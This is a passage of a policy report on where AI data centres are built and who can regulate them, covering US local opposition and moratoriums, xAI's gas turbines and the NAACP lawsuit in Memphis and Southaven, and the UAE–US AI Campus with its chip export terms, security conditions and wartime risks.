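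| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | – | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| Second quarter of 2025 | – | $98 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

The headline figures count delayed projects as well as blocked ones. For the earliest period, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reports that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, which was 72 per cent of the total. A delayed project may open a few months late, and a blocked one may be built in a neighbouring county, so neither figure measures capacity that the country has lost.

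Relae, a separate tracker that counts only cancellations, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, the same as Data Center Watch's first total, but its figure covers a different period and a narrower category. Local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped another four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

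The dollar figures are also weak evidence because they measure planned investment. A company may never intend to spend the full amount it announces, and if it proposes similar projects in several counties while it looks for power, the same investment could be counted more than once. A few very large proposals can also dominate a quarter's total. One Utah project, announced at $100 billion, accounts for more than three quarters of Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter. Megawatts would better measure the computing capacity lost to opposition.

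Causes are harder still to establish. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew a 250-megawatt project after protests and petitions. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). Residents may have influenced those changes, or the company may have had commercial reasons it did not give. People who compile trackers have to decide whether to count such a case.

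Many projects would run late even without opposition. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 American data centres due in 2026 faced delay (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Its reasons included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as community opposition. If a project is already waiting four years for electricity, a one-year moratorium may not delay it further, but a count of projects disrupted by opponents could still include it.

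The recorded number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, then by only ten in the next three. Organising may have surged and then levelled off, but a more thorough search for groups in the first quarter could have produced the same pattern.

Data Center Watch, a project of the commercial AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells its detailed reports and priced an earlier one at $2,500. A firm that sells research on political risk has some interest in that risk looking large, though it also needs customers to trust its numbers. The greater problem is that most readers cannot check the total. The project-level data is in the paid report, and the free summary for the first quarter does not explain how the firm values projects or decides that opposition caused a delay.

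Together, the two trackers are good evidence that opposition is stopping more projects than it did in 2025. They do not show how much computing capacity has moved or been lost, or whether any of it was for frontier training.

### Why people object

Seven in ten Americans opposed having data centres built near their homes in a June 2026 Heatmap Pro poll reported by Rogelberg. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. These figures don't show why people object.

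Opponents give mostly local reasons. Data Center Watch listed higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Trapnell described similar worries among voters in November, as well as concern about how much land data centres occupy. On electricity bills, Lorraine McAvoy, a resident opposed to the Wake County project, argued that "the consumers of the utility" would pay for new infrastructure instead of the developer. Studies that Rogelberg cites project that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by the end of the decade.

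Secrecy adds to the distrust. Developers have asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some states now restrict the practice.

Neither list of reasons includes AI itself, and it is unclear how many opponents object to the technology as well as the building. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Fortune that people on both the left and the right argued against both AI and data centres. Heatmap Pro found that AI infrastructure was least popular among Democrats and young people, but its popularity had fallen among all Americans. In South Carolina, South Dakota and Michigan, opposition is bipartisan or mainly Republican. Vila said that Democrats in those states tended to raise environmental harm, while Republicans worried more about transparency, property values, bills and changes to an area's character.

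A developer can use less water, pay for its own power lines or build further from houses, but none of that would satisfy someone who objects to AI. If opponents' real reasons are local, better-designed projects should face less resistance.

Some supporters of the industry blame foreign influence instead. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing the $100 billion Utah project, has claimed that national groups opposing data centres receive Chinese funding. Experts told Fortune there was little evidence for this and that the opposition was organic.

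### What the federal government can do about local refusals

President Trump condemned New York's order the day after Hochul signed it and accused her of opposing data centres for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). His administration has focused on the approvals that federal agencies control. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for AI data centres needing more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

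The EPA's proposals to loosen air permitting and FERC's intervention in grid connections could also save developers time, but developers would still need zoning approval, which federal agencies cannot grant.

No federal law lets an agency approve a data centre after a council has refused it, and a president cannot create that authority by executive order. Congress probably could create it by statute. In 1996 it limited the grounds on which local governments could refuse mobile phone masts, and it has long let federal regulators approve interstate gas pipelines despite local objections. Congress would have to override state and local rules directly, because the Supreme Court has held that it cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme.

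November's results make such a law harder to pass, since members of Congress would be overruling their own voters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have instead proposed a national moratorium. Trump opposes state AI laws, but when he ordered his staff in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding many of them, he told them to exempt state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

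A week after the midterms, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums. New York's order may be more exposed to federal pressure than a zoning ban because it works through environmental permits. The EPA can take over a state's air permitting programme if it finds the programme inadequate. A takeover would be slow, would invite lawsuits, and would not affect permits that rest on state law alone.

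State legislatures have the clearest power to overrule local refusals, because cities and counties get their zoning authority from the state. Several states have used that power to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers the same approach unlikely for data centres because they are so unpopular.

Building on federal land is one way to avoid a council that opposes data centres, because local zoning does not bind the federal government on its own property. A private company leasing a site there might avoid local zoning too, but it would generally still need state air and water permits and an electricity supply.

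## Memphis and Southaven: opposition to xAI's training site

Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI) built its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to train frontier models. Most of the projects that opponents have delayed elsewhere had no known role in training. City councillors learned of the first Colossus data centre from press reports, and it was running within months. Residents and civil rights groups have since focused on the gas turbines that power the sites.

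### Two data centres in two years

xAI chose a vacant Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis in March 2024 and had the first Colossus running there in July, after 122 days of construction, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of permits and court papers. The American average is about 24 months. By December 2024 Colossus had 100,000 AI chips, and the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI would expand to at least a million.

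xAI's next site, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis but close to the Mississippi state line. By early 2026 Musk had called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts by April. He had also bought a third building nearby, which he said would raise the total to nearly 2 gigawatts. Actual capacity was probably lower. The turbines that supply Colossus 2 could generate only about 495 megawatts in December 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 ranking put New Carlisle ahead of the site, which should not have happened if Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 gigawatts.

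According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), xAI told a federal appeals court in October 2026 that its facilities supported Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as its own Grok models, and that the US military relied on Grok for targeting. It is unclear whether Anthropic and Google train models there or only run finished ones.

### Generating power before the grid could supply it

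Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, could provide only 50 megawatts from an existing substation by August 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies MLGW, approved another 150 megawatts in November. xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines before that approval. Satellite images showed turbines with a capacity of 106 megawatts at the factory in June 2024, before Colossus opened. The number of turbines peaked at 35, which could generate about 420 megawatts, about twice what the utilities had agreed to supply.

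MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told councillors in January 2025 that the shortage was "a physics problem, not a political problem". It came from a connection limit, and residents had no part in it. xAI got past the limit with behind-the-meter power, but this made the company one of the largest industrial polluters in the area, so the dispute moved from the utility to the air regulators.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in another state. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre. xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans on 25 July, and four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit, according to the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) by the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation.

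xAI had 18 turbines at Southaven by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by the following April. In October 2026 the number in dispute was 69, according to Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, although xAI said that month that it had removed nearly a dozen.

### Do turbines on trailers need an air permit?

Regulators in both Tennessee and Mississippi accepted that xAI's temporary turbines did not need permits. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, decided that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines", a category better suited to portable generators on building sites. Mississippi's regulator called the Southaven turbines "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months.

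The NAACP replies that the turbines are not mobile sources of pollution, which Mississippi exempts but does not define. Federal rules define mobile sources as motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines cannot propel themselves, so they could only be nonroad engines. But federal law excludes from that category any engine subject to its standards for new stationary sources, and those standards cover gas turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. The smallest turbines at the first Colossus burned about 60 million an hour.

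On 15 January 2026 the EPA finalised a revision of these standards. The revision confirmed that a turbine can count as stationary even when mounted on a vehicle for portability. The earlier rule already had similar wording, so the revision clarified the law more than it changed it. The EPA had still taken no enforcement action against xAI by May.

The NAACP sued in April under a Clean Air Act provision that lets citizens sue polluters. It wants the judge to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Mississippi's governor also asked for dismissal, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).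 Hardiman reported in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* that the state argued the suit threatened its own ability to regulate.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but not end it, because Congress had meant citizens to be able to sue when governments chose not to enforce the Act. On 30 October, she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit, finding that the turbines were not mobile sources. The state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI that it considered them mobile sources, but the court was not bound by that view, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

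Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The case history in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, published by the NAACP's lawyers, Earthjustice, ends with the ruling of 30 October and lists no decision on an injunction. The Justice Department still opposes the suit. On 23 October it asked Brown to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

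### How much the turbines pollute

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Most figures in the dispute are for potential emissions, which assume the turbines run at full capacity all year.

| Turbines | Air permit | Potential nitrogen oxides (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 35 at the peak | No | 1,000 to 2,100 |
| Colossus, 15 from July 2025 | Yes | 87 |
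| Southaven, 27 in December 2025 | No | 1,733 |
| Southaven, 33 in April 2026 | No | 2,508 |
| Southaven, permanent plant | Yes | About 425 |

By late October, the xAI plant had allegedly emitted more than 5,000 tons of pollution, including 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Federal law treats a plant of this type as a major source above 250 tons. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year.

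The table also shows why the permits matter. The permanent plant would have 41 turbines, but because its permit requires pollution controls, it could emit only about a sixth of the amount calculated for the 33 temporary turbines in April. Only 14 of those 33 had suitable controls, according to the NAACP's expert.

xAI replies that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and expert modelling show the turbines have caused no violations. The NAACP's lawyers point out that four of the region's five ozone monitors exceed the federal limit. Both statements can be true, because an area keeps its official status until the EPA changes it, and the lawyers petitioned for that change in June 2025. But the monitor readings in the petition cover four years, mostly before Colossus existed, so they cannot show what the turbines added.

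The people living nearest the turbines already had reason to worry about air pollution. The first Colossus is near Boxtown, a 99 per cent Black neighbourhood that freed slaves founded in 1863. A 2013 study put the cancer risk from air pollution in the surrounding industrial area at four times the national average. In Southaven, some homes are half a mile from the plant. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, Robert Tipton, an NAACP member in Southaven, asked for "strict guidelines" and the truth about the plant. Other residents have sued over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

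### What the opponents achieved

Opponents of the first Colossus probably helped bring its turbines under a permit. Environmental lawyers first demanded enforcement in August 2024. The health department issued a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, about two weeks after the NAACP gave notice that it would sue. xAI promised that the plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

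The NAACP and a Memphis group, Young, Gifted & Green, still appealed, partly because the permit did not require continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal. It accepted xAI's assurance that the unpermitted turbines had been removed, so it did not rule on whether they had needed permits. By May 2026 the NAACP was citing the same permit as an example of the controls that Southaven lacked.

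Opposition may also have led xAI to put its next turbines in Mississippi. In May 2025 the lawyers published correspondence in which xAI's consultants modelled the pollution from 40 to 90 turbines at a site on Tulane Road in Memphis. The Chamber denied that xAI would put any there, and within three months xAI was installing turbines in Southaven. But Shelby County had by then accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit, so the move gave xAI little legal advantage. xAI may have moved to avoid a hostile public and a pending appeal, or because the land was convenient.

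Residents had less success in Mississippi. Nobody spoke in favour of the permanent plant at a public hearing in February 2026, but the state's permit board approved it unanimously on 10 March. When the permanent turbines were delayed, the regulator let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for five months beyond their 12-month limit.

The opposition does not seem to have delayed frontier training. xAI ran the first Colossus for about a year before getting an air permit, and it had 18 turbines powering Colossus 2 within four months of buying the land. An injunction could have a much larger effect. xAI told the appeals court that without the turbines Grok "would effectively cease to function", though it had a strong incentive to describe the consequences as severe.

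### The Memphis moratorium

Memphis had little chance to refuse Colossus. "The only thing that we can do is land use," councillor Rhonda Logan said in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. The factory was already zoned for industrial use, so xAI could in effect develop it by right.

The city has since had to rely on persuasion. xAI announced an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, so that Colossus would need less drinking water from the local aquifer. When Musk put the plant on hold, the mayor and the head of MLGW responded in public letters. The city has also agreed to spend a quarter of its tax revenue from Colossus within five miles of the site. That share came to $3.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year, for uses including home repairs and neighbourhood clean-up.

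The Memphis council began to consider a moratorium on new data centres in August 2026, after plans for a fourth surprised the city (Blackmore, 2026, *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom*). The council's lawyer questioned whether it would be legal (The Daily Memphian, *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*). A meeting in early October ended in protests and a fist fight (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*).

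An 18-month moratorium failed on 20 October when the council split six to six. Councillors then voted seven to five to halt approvals for 135 days while they review zoning and other rules. If the period began on the day of the vote, it will end in early March 2027. The halt applies to new approvals and leaves Colossus and Colossus 2 running. It could have a larger effect if the council uses the time to require a vote on data centres in industrial zones, because the next developer would then need permission that xAI did not need.

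### What an air regulator can learn about a training run

The health department regulates the turbines' emissions through a permit that limits nitrogen oxides over any 12-month period and requires monthly records. Records of fuel use or running hours would let an official estimate how much electricity the turbines produced. For example, turbines generating 495 megawatts for 90 days would produce about 1,070 gigawatt-hours, which sets a rough ceiling on the computing they could have powered. MLGW could make a similar estimate from the electricity it delivers.

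Neither figure would distinguish training from inference, or identify the developer or the model. An air inspector who suspected that a model was dangerous would have no power under the permit to examine it or order a test. Mississippi's regulator is even further removed, because the turbines are in Mississippi but Colossus 2's chips are in Tennessee. Some states have laws on frontier developers, but these give air regulators no role.

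The lawsuit has revealed more about how the site is used than the permits did, because xAI and the government described its customers and military work to defend it. The court could also interrupt a training run by shutting down the turbines, but it would do so to enforce air pollution law, regardless of how safe the model was.

So far, the only argument anyone has made about training itself has been for keeping the site's power on. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the court that the military's work would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok. The federal government has more authority over frontier models than a county health department or a city council, and it used its influence to protect the site's power supply.

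## Abu Dhabi: the UAE–US AI Campus

People in Abu Dhabi have almost no way to challenge the UAE–US AI Campus, one of the largest AI sites planned outside the United States, whereas residents of Memphis could challenge xAI's power plant at public hearings, before an appeals board and in a federal court. The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit. They plan 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The planned 5 gigawatts is nearly five times what the computing hardware at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw.

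### Who owns, operates and uses it

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is developing the campus. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is building the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). The other partners are OpenAI, the American cloud company Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The UAE has territorial jurisdiction over the site, and the United States has nationality jurisdiction over OpenAI and Oracle.

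The two governments have reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other providers they approve. At the launch, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that "American companies will operate the data centres", as quoted in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

Plans for the other 4 gigawatts are vaguer. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, in the law and policy journal Just Security, pointed out that nobody had explained what access G42 would have to chips it did not own. If G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented space in it, US officials might fear that the UAE could one day take over the chips for its own project.

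Most of the campus's stated purposes involve inference. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes computing for users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population, and access to ChatGPT throughout the UAE. But an unnamed US official, quoted by Just Security, thought the deal could put the world's most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028, with computing power equivalent to about 2 million H100 chips. This is about four fifths of what Epoch AI projected the largest training run would need around then, so the site could be useful for frontier training even if it isn't the leading site. No partner has publicly committed to training a model there.

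### Are the first 200 megawatts running?

The first phase consists of two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026 the date had slipped to the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Both buildings were complete by 8 December (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026).

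It is unclear whether any chips are running in the two buildings. In mid-November Epoch AI still put the site's capacity at zero. It had projected that both buildings would be operating by 1 December, but based that date on satellite images that were a year old. Those images also showed no clear sign of work on further buildings. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, which conflicts with the 200 megawatts that G42 and OpenAI have announced.

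Once full, the two buildings would hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents and could draw about a fifth as much power as the hardware already at New Carlisle.

### How the state approves its own project

Abu Dhabi is a monarchy where no elected council votes on land use, and state-controlled companies supply its electricity. The people promoting the campus also hold senior positions in the state. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the president's brother. He also chairs the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology. Al Mubarak, whose fund has a stake in G42, is the council's secretary general, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The emirate has planning and environmental agencies, but an official who refused the campus would be opposing some of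 the most powerful people in the country.

This arrangement saves time at the start. According to Epoch AI, land clearing began on 9 June 2025, 25 days after the launch, whereas Prince William County took 29 months to reach a vote on the Digital Gateway. Construction has not been unusually fast. The two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing, while American AI data centres average about 24 months from approval to running chips.

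Residents have very little room to object, because the authorities do not tolerate unauthorised protest. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to prison for demonstrating in the UAE against Bangladesh's government, though the UAE's president pardoned them that September. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who can lose their right to live in the country. The lack of a reported local campaign against the campus is therefore weak evidence that people support it.

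The public also did not know where the campus was for nearly a year. In April 2026, Iran revealed a location in a video threatening the site, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Even a state that controls its utilities has to find enough electricity for a campus this large. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Ireland's data centres together use a slightly smaller share of Ireland's electricity.

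### Chips and export licences

US approvals were slower than the UAE's. The UAE could provide land and power by decree, but exporters needed a US licence for every shipment of advanced chips, and the first licences came about five months after the launch.

| Date | Who could receive chips | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American companies, including Oracle | Licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips |
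| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent, on security and reporting conditions |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed |
| April 2027 | G42 and Core42 | Exemption ends unless they become American companies or win a new approval |

The October licences were for American customers' projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce approved G42's own purchases a month later in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By May 2026 the first chips had arrived in the UAE, according to the country's ambassador in Washington.

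The 2025 deal reportedly allows the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating on the campus. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that 35,000 chips would fill about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, G42's 100,000 chips a year would fill a little under 300 megawatts, and the full 500,000 about 1.4 gigawatts. The yearly limit would therefore restrict G42 much more than the campus as a whole.

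Since 10 July 2026, approved recipients have not needed licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names the eight American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, which has called for keeping chips in democratic countries, is not among them. The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list, and the usual bans on dangerous uses and users remain in place. The rule does not mention a yearly limit, so it is unclear whether the 500,000 figure still applies.

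The July rule gives G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, though *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April. Bloomberg reported in September that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment. Such a sale could give the United States nationality jurisdiction over the owner of the chips as well as over the companies using them.

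### The security conditions and what remains secret

The present terms build on an earlier deal between G42 and Microsoft. The Biden administration offered the UAE computing power with conditions, as CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* explains. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, after G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite the name, the US government was not formally a party to the agreement, though officials helped shape and publicly supported it. Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

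G42 has developed rules for the campus, called the Regulated Technology Environment. According to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), they involve regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments". The ambassador did not explain who would carry out the audits or what they could examine.

G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and every token, the small unit of text that a model processes. American officials could check in real time whether anyone was using the chips without authorisation. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the system voluntary, which suggests that G42 could withdraw from it, though the company might then lose its chips. The system's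 stated purpose is to enforce export controls. Its workload records might also reveal a large training run, but neither government has said that it would use the system to judge whether a model was dangerous.

The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop buyers from diverting American goods. That gives the United States some physical presence, though the July rule does not describe any right to enter the campus.

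Very little of the agreement between the governments is public. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) contains only four short paragraphs of the text, which promise "robust US security standards" without listing any and set up a working group to monitor progress. In 2025 Just Security listed the main unknowns: what control the United States would have over the use of the chips, what information it would receive, what penalties it could impose, and who could use the data centres remotely. Neither the framework nor the July rule settles whether American officials can inspect the site. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, suggested publicising the security requirements.

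### Could American law apply inside the campus?

Some commentators have proposed making the Gulf sites "data embassies", where data would be under American jurisdiction despite being stored abroad. Estonia already has a small one in Luxembourg, where it keeps backup copies of government records under a 2017 treaty that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without permission. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states, or companies under a foreign state's law, run data centres on similar terms. The UAE already lets American customs officers carry out inspections at an airport facility in Abu Dhabi, so it has accepted some enforcement of American law on its territory.

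Estonia's arrangement covers one government's own records. A campus owned by an Emirati company and used by several American ones would be harder to fit into such a treaty, which would have to cover computation and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as well as stored data. The treaty could protect OpenAI from an Emirati demand for its data without giving American safety officials any right to inspect a training run, unless the two governments agreed to that separately. The UAE would still control the land and power supply. Just Security could not establish whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it.

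### What the UAE promised in return

In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has promised that the company will match in the United States whatever it builds at home. The US granted the October licences only after the UAE had made concrete plans for reciprocal investment, according to a US official quoted in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The official would not disclose the value of the investment or the chips, so outsiders cannot check whether the two match.

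The UAE's often-quoted pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States is a poor measure of what it gave in exchange for the chips, because the pledge came before the campus deal and covers much more than AI.

Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee doubt this. Their *American National Security for Sale* cites reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm, and that American technology supplied through G42 had helped improve China's missiles. Both reports concern events before the current monitoring began, but they help explain why the conditions matter.

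### The case for and against the deal

Supporters argue that the United States needs more computing power than it can build alone to stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute describes the competition as a "compute marathon" in which partners abroad add to American capacity. The Gulf states also have money and energy to offer, and a deal ties them to American chips and cloud companies. If the United States had refused, they might have bought from Huawei instead.

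The argument about Huawei was weak when the two governments made the deal. Just Security cited estimates that a Chinese manufacturer would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, probably too few for China's own needs. The first planned deployment of those chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000. China could offer the UAE small projects but had no comparable replacement for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

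Critics object to putting so much critical infrastructure in an authoritarian state whose interests only partly match America's. Brookings warns that a host country could gain leverage over the United States during a diplomatic dispute, because moving a large site would be slow and expensive. It compares this to American dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it does not expect AI data centres to become as concentrated. In an extreme case, the UAE could seize the chips. The United States could respond by stopping exports and technical support, but that would not immediately disable the chips already there.

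Just Security also predicted that companies able to build in the Gulf would lobby less for faster permits and better power supplies at home. It suggested making later chip deliveries conditional on equal progress in the United States. If G42 keeps its promise to match its investments, that would partly address this concern.

Sheikh Tahnoon's business dealings with the Trump family have drawn a separate objection. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to the sheikh bought 49 per cent of the family's cryptocurrency firm, World Liberty Financial. Senate Banking Democrats described the policies that followed as a possible "pay to play" scheme. When the Commerce Department issued its July rule, Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, objected that the rule let chips go to the sheikh's company without a licence.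 An August letter from the Senate Banking Committee cited a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead. Helberg rejected the charge of favouritism, arguing that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

The deal's safety depends heavily on conditions that neither government has published. If American officials can audit the site and see who is using the chips, large-scale diversion to China would be difficult to hide. Monitoring would do little to prevent the UAE from using the campus as leverage or seizing it, because the UAE could do either openly.

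### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

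In April Iran's armed forces released their video about Stargate UAE. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted during the war.

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, The Straits Times reported. Four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. They also discussed missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt would go ahead at its current site with some added protection.

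G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review, which does not rule out the changes Reuters described. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision, or what dispersal would cost.

Dispersal would make the campus harder to destroy but somewhat less convenient for training, since a developer might have to link several sites for one run. It might also complicate approval, because the UAE's mountains are partly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers. Oversight might be harder too, because satellites would show much less of a data centre inside a mountain. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a site from a long attack by cheap drones, or from damage to the power plants that supply it.

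The war made the Gulf more dangerous for data centres, but it also helped the UAE get chips. The July rule cites the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a similar strategy but less favourable chip terms. Its AI company, Humain, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. The 2025 deal reportedly gave Saudi Arabia access to about 1 gigawatt of AI computing, a fifth of the UAE's planned total. That November, Humain received approval for up to 35,000 chips, the same as G42. The July 2026 rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, and the earlier rules required exporters to have licences to send chips there.

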